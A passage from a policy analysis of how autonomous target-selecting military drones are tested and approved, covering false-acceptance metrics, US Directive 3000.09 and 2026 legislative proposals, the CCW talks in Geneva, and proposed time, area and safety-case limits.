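The manual's guidance on independent data is strong, but the metrics it names fit this problem less well. It requires test plans to include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and to explain how testers will derive others for the specific system. Recall is the detection probability. Precision is the share of declared targets that are real, so it depends on the mix of objects in the test.

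Suppose a drone takes two tests, each with 1,000 real targets. The first test also contains 1,000 false targets, and the second only 100. In each test the drone detects 900 real targets and accepts ten false ones. Recall is 90 per cent and precision 98.9 per cent both times, but the false acceptance probability is 1 per cent in the first test and 10 per cent in the second. Accuracy falls only from 94.5 to 90 per cent. The manual allows testers to report false acceptances by object type, but requiring them to do so would be better.

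The manual also does not yet apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. If a drone learned its search behaviour this way, the manual would not cover that behaviour, even if it covered the drone's recogniser.

The guidebook on autonomous systems recommends using early results to drop test conditions in which the system is already known to fail or succeed easily. Dropping them saves money when the aim is to find the limits of performance, but the remaining tests, like a test of hard cases, can't replace a random sample of ordinary objects.

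Livermore and Leonard's handbook adapts a pilot's grading sheet to autonomous aircraft, with marks from 0 to 4 for elements such as navigation, decision making and weapons employment, and a "dangerous" grade that ends the test. The sheet has no separate line for telling real targets from false ones, though they note that it is not complete. These grades help evaluators judge how a drone behaves on one flight, but they can't reveal an error that occurs once in 5,000 encounters.

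The handbook also tells teams to expect failures and to keep updating and retesting the system until it meets the minimum standard. That is normal in development, but in a final acceptance test, testers should use fresh data for each new version and list the failed versions in their report.

Civilian drone standards don't measure whether a drone can tell a target from a decoy. *Test Methods for Evaluating Aerial Drones* (2023) describes tests that NIST, the American standards institute, runs with ASTM International, another standards organisation. A pilot flies around a course of white and black buckets and lines up the camera with each one. A complete ring in the picture earns five points and a broken ring earns one. In some trials, the pilot also reads the direction of increasingly small gaps, down to a millimetre wide, in symbols inside the buckets. A full trial is worth up to 100 points,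 and each organisation can set its own pass mark.

These tests are cheap and repeatable, and people in different places can compare their scores. They measure whether a drone can hold its position and whether its camera can resolve fine detail. But none of the buckets is a decoy, and the pilot does the recognising, so a drone with no target recognition software could score 100.

### No public test combines the main elements

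No published flight test appears to have combined hours without contact, realistic decoys and a measured false acceptance probability. The radar evaluation in Dougherty's study used recorded images, the Swedish ALMA demonstration lasted only a few minutes, and the Czech navigation flights did not involve targets. Armed forces may have carried out a fuller test in secret, but outsiders can't use its results to check a maker's claims.

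## What must a weapon pass before its own military may field it?

Under the latest public American rules, a drone that selects its own targets needs realistic testing, a legal review and two rounds of senior approval before it can enter service, but there is no limit on how often it may attack the wrong object. These rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive of the same name. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023), the new version refined the review process but still did not ban the development or deployment of such weapons.

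In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to what a drone has to pass.

### Which drones need senior approval

The directive does not require senior approval for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone sent to find any T-72 in an area therefore needs senior approval, while a drone that a pilot has locked onto one tank does not.

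Most of the other exemptions cover supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or vessels. The last covers weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. A drone searching for targets to destroy fits none of these. It also could not count as supervised while out of contact, because the operator of a supervised system must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

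The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is harder to apply to a munition that finds its target after launch. Such a munition can qualify if troops use it in a way that makes it as likely as possible that its seeker will see only the targets an operator selected. This condition is reasonable for a short flight to a known position, but in Just Security's example of the scattered tank formation, twenty minutes are enough for the selected tanks to disperse and other vehicles to arrive. The directive sets no maximum age for the operator's selection, so a military service could describe a fairly long search as semi-autonomous and avoid the senior review. The directive does call for a written record of why a weapon is exempt. A Pentagon working group can also advise on doubtful cases, but only when a service asks.

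### What the officials check

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development begins. The weapon must be approved again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment taking the place of the under secretary for research and engineering.

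At the first review, officials must verify that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the way the weapon selects targets "accounts for risks to non-targets". They also check that test plans and a preliminary legal review exist. At the second review, they verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that lawyers have completed their review, and that someone will monitor changes in the environment that could cause failures.

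A commander could exercise the required human judgment before launch by choosing the area, the target types and the time limit. A person need not approve each attack, since an autonomous weapon by definition needs no further intervention. How much judgment is enough remains open, and Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase "human judgment" has lacked a clear definition.

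The directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its glossary lists decoys, jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure. Testers therefore have good grounds to demand an independent decoy team and flights with the communications link cut, although the directive does not specify how many decoys or flight hours they need.

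A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. A drone with a recogniser retrained to reject a new decoy might need it, but the directive does not define "substantially". The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the software, which is useful when an error appears in the field. But if the Pentagon treats retraining as a minor change, a drone could fly with software quite different from what the officials approved.

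Nobody outside the government can tell how strict the reviews are. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review under the 2012 directive. At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems. The Pentagon still disclosed little about the process in 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The lack of known reviews could mean that no weapon needed one, that the services avoided proposing weapons that would need one, or that the reviews were secret.

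### Lost contact, time and area

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A drone out of contact cannot obtain that input, so it must terminate the engagement.

This supports giving a drone authority to attack that expires, but it sets no limit in hours or square kilometres. A commander could intend a ten-hour search over hundreds of square kilometres. The directive also has no specific rule on navigation error, so the reviewers would have to ask whether the drone can detect when it has left the approved area.

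If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost communications, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) explicitly barred it from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 text leaves out the sentence containing this rule.

The omission may matter less than it seems, because the 2023 exemption covers only semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. A drone designed to start choosing targets when its link failed would have such a mode and would need senior review. The 2012 rule was also a condition for avoiding that review, so officials could have approved such a drone under either version. But designers now have to infer from a definition what a semi-autonomous drone must not do after losing contact, which the 2012 version stated directly.

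The 2023 text also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which requires the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. Only a timer or an onboard check could disengage or deactivate a drone that is out of contact, and the directive does not specify whether such measures are enough.

### Acceptable risk without a number

Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. Officials could in principle approve one drone with a mission error probability of 0.1 per cent and another with 10 per cent, if they judged each level acceptable for that drone's purpose.

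The Pentagon's directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The directive contains no such thresholds, and none appear to be public.

A drone hunting warships far out at sea can tolerate a higher false acceptance probability than one hunting launchers near a town. That is a fair argument for leaving limits out of a general directive, but each mission still needs its own limit. Attacks on decoys and attacks on buses would also need separate limits, since both could count as unintended engagements under the directive's definition.

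### Waivers for urgent need

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The 2012 waiver clause excluded the legal review from what could be waived, and the 2023 clause does not repeat this exception. However, a separate part of the 2023 text still requires the services to carry out legal reviews, and the testing rules are outside the section that the waiver covers. On a close reading, a waiver leaves the legal review and testing requirements in place but removes the requirement for senior officials to verify that both were done properly.

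Congress has since required the Pentagon to report these waivers. Under AGORA's text of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the secretary of defense must notify the defence committees within 30 days after issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and the waiver's expected duration.

The law makes it harder to keep a waiver secret, but it does not delay the weapon's use. A drone could fly missions for almost a month before the committees learned of the waiver. The law also covers any successor to Directive 3000.09, so it will still apply after the update. But if the new version required senior review for fewer weapons, fewer would need a waiver and Congress would receive fewer notices.

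### The update ordered in 2026

Trump gave the order in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which he signed on 5 June 2026. Besides the 90-day update, the memorandum requires annual reviews of the directive to keep up with changes in AI. These reviews could correct outdated rules and add the missing provision on lost contact, but they also give each administration a regular opportunity to loosen the rules.

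A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the Pentagon was doing to prevent unintended harm. In the letter, which DefenseScoop obtained, he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an allied country might then stop American forces from using its bases or airspace. An enemy would therefore have a reason to provoke such an incident. This is a military argument for careful testing, especially of drones, because a convincing decoy placed near civilians could lead a drone to kill them as well as waste a munition.

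In January 2026, according to Liang, Hegseth also ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. When the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon took coercive measures against it. Suppliers' restrictions are a poor substitute for public rules, but removing those restrictions makes a drone's safety depend more on the government's own reviews. The April targeting doctrine that Bloomberg reported on adds no ethical guidelines.

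### What Congress might add

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for 2027 that would make the senior review a legal requirement, so that the Pentagon could no longer drop it by rewriting its own directive. According to Liang, the bill would also set testing criteria and specify features that autonomous weapons must have. Some of those features are difficult or impossible for a drone to provide while out of contact.

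| Feature in the draft | Drone in contact | Drone out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision by a human operator | Operator watches the search | Nobody can watch |
| A way to intervene or end an attack | Operator sends an order to stop | Only an onboard timer or check can act |
| A fail-safe that enables manual control | Operator takes over | Nobody can take over until contact returns |
| Records of target selection data and logic | Drone sends or stores them | Stored records may be lost in the explosion |

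If the law required these features to work throughout a mission, it would in effect ban drones from selecting targets on their own while out of contact. Under a looser reading, a drone would need the features only when its link works, which would do little for the riskiest missions. The committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it probably did not intend a ban. Congress could settle the matter by stating which features must work without a link.

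The bill would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could reveal that several units had reported the same recogniser mistaking the same kind of lorry for a launcher. To calculate an error rate, the Pentagon would also need to record how many missions the drones flew and how many false targets they met. Errors by drones that are out of contact and destroy themselves would be the least likely to be reported.

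The House committee's version is less demanding. It instructs the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but lets it decide more of the details.

By 4 December 2026 neither version had become law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July. A Senate motion to begin work on the committee's bill failed that month because it won 50 votes to 46 but needed 60. Staff began negotiating a compromise in September, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) considered it likely to pass eventually, despite disputes over spending and the war with Iran. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that the leaders of the two armed services committees were still working on it after Thanksgiving.

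On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a larger package that might include the defence bill. Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that the text might appear that weekend, so it is not yet known whether it will keep the test criteria and the repository. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. The provisions could still return, because they largely follow a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee in the new Congress.

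### Who would do the testing

The Senate draft would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. This Pentagon office oversees testing independently of the services that buy the weapons. But the administration's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. The request had not yet become a full-year budget, and temporary legislation was keeping the Pentagon at the previous year's funding levels until 11 December.

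Such a cut would matter more for autonomous drones than for many other weapons, because their recognisers need so many test encounters. The directive would still require "rigorous" testing, but the office would have fewer people to judge whether a service's tests were rigorous.

Section 917 of the Senate draft would create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own operational test authority, as National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains. Specialists in such a command could understand drones better than a general test office does. But they would work for an organisation whose success depended on getting drones into service, so they could not replace an outside check.

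Hegseth is already preparing a similar organisation. On 30 September 2026 he created Project Agincourt to plan an Autonomous Warfare Command and change how the Pentagon buys autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November, obtained for the article, that requires the command to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

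The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, want "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to determine which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers. In their October letter, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they also promise that no system will be declared ready on paper. This would be better than relying on manufacturers' claims, and soldiers may find practical faults that engineers miss.

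But these sources of evidence are much better at measuring successful attacks than rare wrong ones. Twenty realistic competition missions without a wrong attack would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that a drone's chance of making one was below about 14 per cent per mission. A military can then buy so many drones that even a rare error leads to many wrong attacks. Defense Daily reports that one finalist in a Pentagon drone competition in September won an award to build 5,000 drones, but does not say how autonomous they are.

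Combat performance is also a poor measure for a drone that sends nothing back. An operator using target lock can usually see what the drone is about to hit. If the drone attacked while out of contact, somebody would have to reach the site or photograph it clearly enough to tell a destroyed launcher from a destroyed decoy. Approval must also come before combat use, because under the directive any operational use, even of a prototype, is fielding.

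### What other countries require

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024. They apply to military AI in general, from office software to weapons, so they usefully cover software that supplies a drone with targets but is not part of the weapon. They also make named senior people responsible for the AI's risks. However, JSP 936 is less specific than the American directive about weapons that select their own targets and, like the directive, it sets no maximum false acceptance probability.

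NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Like the Pentagon's, they call for testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Members still decide which weapons to field, so the principles cannot keep a drone out of service. They also leave unsolved, as the Pentagon's do, the problem of deactivating a drone that is out of contact.

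The most widely shared requirement is a legal weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires every party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. This duty applies when a state studies, develops, buys or adopts the weapon, so a party that imports a finished drone must review it too. Article 36 does not prescribe a test method, require an outside reviewer or oblige the state to publish the result.

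A weapons review is only as good as its evidence. Lawyers can usually judge a weapon that contains a banned chemical by its design, but they need test results to judge a drone that selects its own targets. If the only available tests lasted ten minutes on an empty range, careful reviewers should either restrict the drone to similar conditions or refuse approval. A later change to the software, target list or mission length could make both the test evidence and the review out of date.

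Russia, China and Ukraine are parties to the protocol and have this duty. The United States and Israel are not, although American policy requires legal reviews anyway. Apart from the United States, none of these countries is known to have published a fielding rule for autonomous weapons as detailed as Directive 3000.09. Russia has reportedly used the V2U, but there is no public record of the tests it passed. Ukraine's experience is mostly with target lock, and Israel's Harpy homes in on radars, so outsiders cannot learn from either how these countries would test a camera-based recogniser. Secrecy makes it hard to check claims that a rival has looser rules or safer drones, but it does not show that these countries skip testing.

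### The dispute over speed

The Straits Times article *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes Hegseth as saying, when he announced the new command, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." It also cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Soldiers can die because their side is still testing drones when the enemy already has effective ones. A recogniser can also pass a long test against decoys that the enemy has already replaced.

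In a memo signed on 28 September, Hegseth applied this reasoning to weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under the memo, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and officials can give temporary approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he later issued a corrected copy, so some details may have changed.

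The case for fielding these weapons quickly is strong, because a base without them may have no protection against an attack already under way. The case is weaker for a drone sent to search a wide area for launchers. With a delay, some launchers may survive and be used to kill people, but a commander can sometimes use a crewed aircraft, a missile or a drone with target lock instead. Delay does more harm where jamming or air defences rule out every alternative.

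The argument that rivals will not wait is less persuasive on its own. A rival's untested drone might be dangerous, or it might waste its munitions on decoys. Fielding a similar drone quickly gives an armed force an advantage only if it can find real targets, which testing has to establish. The argument does support starting tests earlier and giving testers more aircraft.

Using more aircraft can considerably shorten even a large test. The 15,000-encounter test described earlier would take about 3,000 flight hours. Two aircraft each flying five hours a day would need 300 days, while 20 would need 30. Other parts of the work would add time, but much of the delay depends on how much the government will spend, so slow testing is a hard reason to defend for cutting the test office.

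Independent testing can't prevent every wrong attack. Tests had exposed Patriot's misclassifications before the 2003 shootdowns but did not keep the system out of service. Independent testers therefore need a way to stop or restrict a weapon when they find such a fault, because otherwise more flight hours may only add evidence of a known danger.

Temporary approval could meet part of the demand for speed if it limited the drone to conditions testers had already covered. For example, a force could field a drone for one-hour daytime searches over an area without civilian traffic while captive-carry flights continued elsewhere. The approval would need an expiry date, and the Pentagon would have to let it lapse if the remaining tests had not taken place. The drone's software would also need to enforce the limits, because a written restriction is easy to ignore when a more valuable target appears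 just outside the approved area.

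## Which limits on use have been proposed, and what would they achieve?

No international rule yet limits how long a drone may search while out of contact, or how large an area it may cover. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument but did not decide whether it will be binding. In the running example, a time limit that cut the search from ten hours to one would allow a false acceptance probability of about 0.2 per cent instead of 0.02 per cent for the same mission risk, so testers would need about 1,500 error-free encounters instead of 15,000.

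### Who wants which limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people directly (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). For other autonomous weapons, it calls for limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use (ICRC, 2026).

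A ban on unpredictable weapons would not necessarily cover an unreliable drone. The drone in the running example has a 39 per cent chance of a wrong attack over ten hours. A commander with good test data could predict that figure, though not which vehicle the drone would hit. The draft ban that the ICRC supports is stricter because it also covers weapons whose effects users cannot limit as the law of war requires, but neither ban sets a numerical limit on the chance of a wrong attack.

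The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposes restricting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. A bus can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be back in civilian use by the time a drone strikes it.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty that bans both weapons that target people and weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

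Several military powers oppose a new treaty. Russia sees no convincing case for further restrictions and thinks that each state should choose its own form of human control, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians, but gave no error rates to support this. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye accepts a document that records where states agree, as long as it does not become the basis for a binding one. (Software produced these transcripts, and they are not official records.)

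States that would never sign a treaty may accept non-binding principles. Governments can revise such principles quickly, but they can also abandon them, as the Pentagon did with its 1 per cent deadline for cluster munitions. The main military powers may reject even a voluntary text. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States had refused to sign a joint text on military AI by February 2026. A principle that calls for "appropriate" limits would also do little in the running example, because one government could consider ten hours appropriate and another only one hour.

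### What human control could mean without a link

A treaty requiring meaningful human control could ban drones from selecting targets while out of contact or allow it under certain conditions, depending on when a person must exercise that control.

During the last week of expert talks, delegates discussed a proposal that people must "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout a weapon's operation. Nobody has that capacity once the link is gone. The rule would therefore forbid both the one-hour and the ten-hour search, however accurate the recogniser was.

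Singapore objected, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that constant control contradicts the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where people have only seconds to react. The air defence example is persuasive but applies poorly to a drone that searches for hours, because an operator would have plenty of time to look at a picture of a suspected launcher if the drone could send one. A ban would prevent armed forces from carrying out missions on which the drone can't send pictures, although they could still use target lock.

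The ICRC itself took a less restrictive position, telling the same meeting that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but that people must control its effects in each attack. They could do this before launch by limiting the search to a small area and a short time. Israel likewise argued that people can exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon. The ICRC still wants limits on use to be compulsory, whereas Canada said it did not regard the listed measures as cumulative obligations.

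### What governments agreed in September 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, an expert group from these states adopted a set of "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The elements are not a treaty, and the group left open the legal nature of any future instrument.

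The elements cover weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. On the last evening, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, recorded an understanding that this includes a weapon that chooses its own targets from a class, such as any launcher in an area. The text treats differently an attack on a particular formation that people have already identified. Ireland had warned that such an exception creates a loophole, according to a United Nations transcript, because the operator's assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates. The American directive has a similar gap, since neither text sets a maximum age for the operator's selection.

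The December 2025 draft of the expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) listed several measures that would matter for a drone out of contact. States should limit the drone's target types, search time, area and number of attacks, and ensure that someone can deactivate it in time or that it can destroy or neutralise itself. According to the ICRC's working paper, the July 2026 draft added requirements for predictability and reliability.

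| Topic | Earlier drafts | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Target identification, selection and engagement must be adequately predictable and reliable | No reference to predictability or reliability, according to Human Rights Watch; people must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects, according to the chair |
| Testing | Tests in realistic and varied conditions | The chair describes measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, but does not mention testing by name |
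| Duration and area | States should limit both, with no maximum given | Neither the chair nor Human Rights Watch mentions a maximum |
| Control | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |

The source for the deletions is *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) by Human Rights Watch, which blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria also complained at a later meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The reliability safeguards were deleted very late, since Armenia was still welcoming them on 3 September, according to that day's United Nations transcript.

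Some delegations had objected that certain terms in the draft were not agreed terms in the law of war and that states interpreted them differently. That is a fair complaint about a word like "reliable", but the group could have answered it by defining the word through error rates and test conditions. The remaining requirement is weaker, because a commander who reads that a drone has a 39 per cent chance of a wrong attack understands its effects, but this doesn't make the drone more reliable.

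Human Rights Watch also reports that the group removed references to design and development. This is a serious loss for a recogniser, because its makers largely determine its error rate when they choose the training data and the threshold. The chair dropped a separate paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. He explained that some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties.

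Israel supported the new word order in "control and human judgment" because the old phrase could suggest continuous control over a weapon in operation. Türkiye stated for the record that the final wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. A government could therefore accept the text and still use drones that select targets while out of contact.

Accounts of the final text's legal scope differ slightly. Human Rights Watch says it refers only to international humanitarian law, while the chair described control as ensuring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which can include other rules.

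### What the review conference decided

The convention's parties hold a review conference every five years, most recently in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). On 21 November, after a night of argument, the conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine, which has more recent experience with armed drones than almost any other country, was among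 the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are reasonable. After years of discussing elements, the parties now have a mandate to develop an instrument, but any of them can still block it in 2028.

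Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where no opponent would have a veto. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations, so the talks would have plenty of participants. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the three leading opponents all make such weapons or the technology for them. An outside treaty might still influence those states by making such drones harder to export or to use alongside allies.

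### What time and area limits would achieve

In the running example, the drone covers 50 square kilometres and meets five false targets an hour. The table shows what different limits would require if the commander accepts a 1 per cent mission error probability.

| Mission | False targets met on average | Highest false acceptance probability | Error-free encounters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-hour search | 50 | 0.02% | 15,000 |
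| One-hour search | 5 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| One pass over 25 square kilometres, parked vehicles only | 2.5 | 0.4% | 750 |
| Ten hours circling over a road in the same area, five new vehicles an hour | 50 | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| Ten-hour search of ground with a tenth as many false targets | 5 | 0.2% | 1,500 |

At five encounters an hour, the one-hour limit cuts the flying needed to collect the test data from 3,000 hours to 300. An area limit can cut it further when the vehicles are parked, but doesn't cut it at all if the drone circles over a road while new traffic arrives. A treaty or national rule would therefore need to limit both time and area. Planners can get the same benefit as the one-hour limit by choosing areas with fewer vehicles, if the number of vehicles is estimated correctly.

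A time limit would make it easier to keep the risk of each mission low, but it might not reduce the total risk, because an armed force could replace one ten-hour mission with ten one-hour missions. If each carried a 1 per cent risk of a wrong attack, the chance of at least one across all ten would be almost 10 per cent. The drones would meet as many false targets in total as on a single ten-hour mission, but the recogniser could have ten times the error rate and still meet the 1 per cent limit. The rule would therefore also have to limit the risk over a whole campaign. Shorter missions would still help, since each drone would start with fresh intelligence and a corrected position.

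How much military effectiveness a time limit would sacrifice depends on how much the attacker already knows about the target's location. Suppose a launcher is equally likely to be anywhere in the 500 square kilometres that a drone could search in ten hours. With a detection probability of 90 per cent and few false acceptances, the drone would find the launcher on about 90 per cent of ten-hour missions but only about 9 per cent of one-hour missions. Searching the whole area in an hour would take ten drones. If reconnaissance had already narrowed the location to 50 square kilometres, a one-hour limit would barely reduce the chance of finding the launcher. Similarly, in Kish and colleagues' third scenario, searching far beyond the target's reported position added many false targets but hardly improved the chance of finding the real one.

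Any time limit has to specify when the clock starts. If it starts at launch, a drone that needs two hours to reach its area can never search under a one-hour limit. If it starts on arrival, the same drone may begin its search with orders that are two hours old. Separate limits on search time and on time since last contact would avoid both problems.

An enemy could exploit an area limit by moving launchers next to villages, where the drones are not allowed to search. Commanders would then have to attack those launchers with a crewed aircraft or a drone with a working link, or leave them alone. This is a real drawback, but without the limit, drones would search where mistakes are most likely to kill civilians.

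### What limits on target type and scale would add

Restricting drones to objects that are military by nature prevents some wrongful attacks in which the recogniser has identified the object correctly, such as an attack on a bus that no longer carries soldiers. It does not help when the recogniser mistakes an ordinary bus for a launcher, or with decoys, which usually imitate tanks and launchers. The drone could also still attack a tank whose crew has surrendered.

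A shorter target list can make recognition easier if it excludes targets that look like civilian vehicles. Suppose the drone meets 40 civilian vehicles and only four resemble anything left on the list. If it never accepted the other 36, it could accept similar vehicles at a rate of up to 0.25 per cent, instead of 0.025 per cent across all 40. But testers would first have to show that it almost never accepted vehicles like the other 36, which could take as many encounters as the shorter list was meant to save. Limiting target types may therefore reduce the real risk without reducing testing much.

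The ICRC's rule would be a major disadvantage against an army that moves its ammunition in ordinary lorries. The lorries can be lawful targets, but the rule would bar autonomous drones from attacking them. People would have to identify them first.

Limits on scale matter mainly when drones share the same error. A rule that only two drones may attack before someone checks the result would limit that error to two strikes. The December 2025 draft included the number of attacks among its limits, but a later version left it out. Portugal, Ireland and Egypt were among those that wanted it restored.

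### How could anyone check?

A drone whose software limits it to a one-hour search can look exactly like one with a ten-hour limit, and an update could change the limit overnight. Physical limits are easier to inspect. A drone whose battery lasts an hour can't search for ten, but its short range would make it useless for many of the missions armed forces want.

Before each launch, a government could give an independent body a sealed record of the mission's area, target list and time limit. After a suspected wrong attack, the body could compare what the drone was allowed to do with where it struck, what it hit and any data recovered from the wreckage. This depends on the government's cooperation, and the body would learn little if the explosion destroyed the drone's memory. It can also be hard to establish whether the drone or a person chose the target.

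The September text is unlikely to help much with this. Türkiye put on record that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data. Inspectors could measure error rates without either, by running the finished recogniser on their own secret recordings and counting its mistakes. But states might refuse because the results would reveal which decoys worked, so independent national testers are a more realistic starting point than foreign inspectors.

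### Certification through a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Engineers write them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. A safety case for an armed drone could support a certificate for a stated operating envelope, which would be more useful than a general claim that the drone is reliable.

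For example, a maker might claim that the drone has less than a 1 per cent chance of a wrong attack during a one-hour daytime search over a certain kind of farmland. The argument would depend on at least four further claims:

- The drone meets no more than five false targets on average, as traffic surveys show.
- It accepts no more than 0.2 per cent of them, as the encounter tests show.
- It stays within the approved area when satellite navigation fails.
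- It stops attacking when its hour is over.

Setting out the argument this way makes its weak point easier to find. If the drone actually met 20 false targets an hour, the mission error probability would rise to about 4 per cent even though the recogniser had passed its test. The structure also shows how doubts add up, since reviewers who are 95 per cent sure of each of the four claims may be only 80 per cent sure that all four are true.

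A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Its safety case had failed to deal with the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the work had suffered from a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. A drone maker who wants a sale also has a reason to look for evidence in the drone's favour, so the reviewers should be independent and try to prove the case wrong.

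### What a deployment certificate could contain

A deployment certificate would state where, when and for how long an armed force may use one version of a drone. It would be issued after the national approvals and legal review and would not replace them. The table separates items that build on existing proposals from the author's additions, and uses the one-hour search as an example.

| Item | Existing proposal | Author's addition |
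|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Limits on target types, area, duration and number of attacks, from GGE on LAWS | Only the terrain, light and weather that testers have covered |
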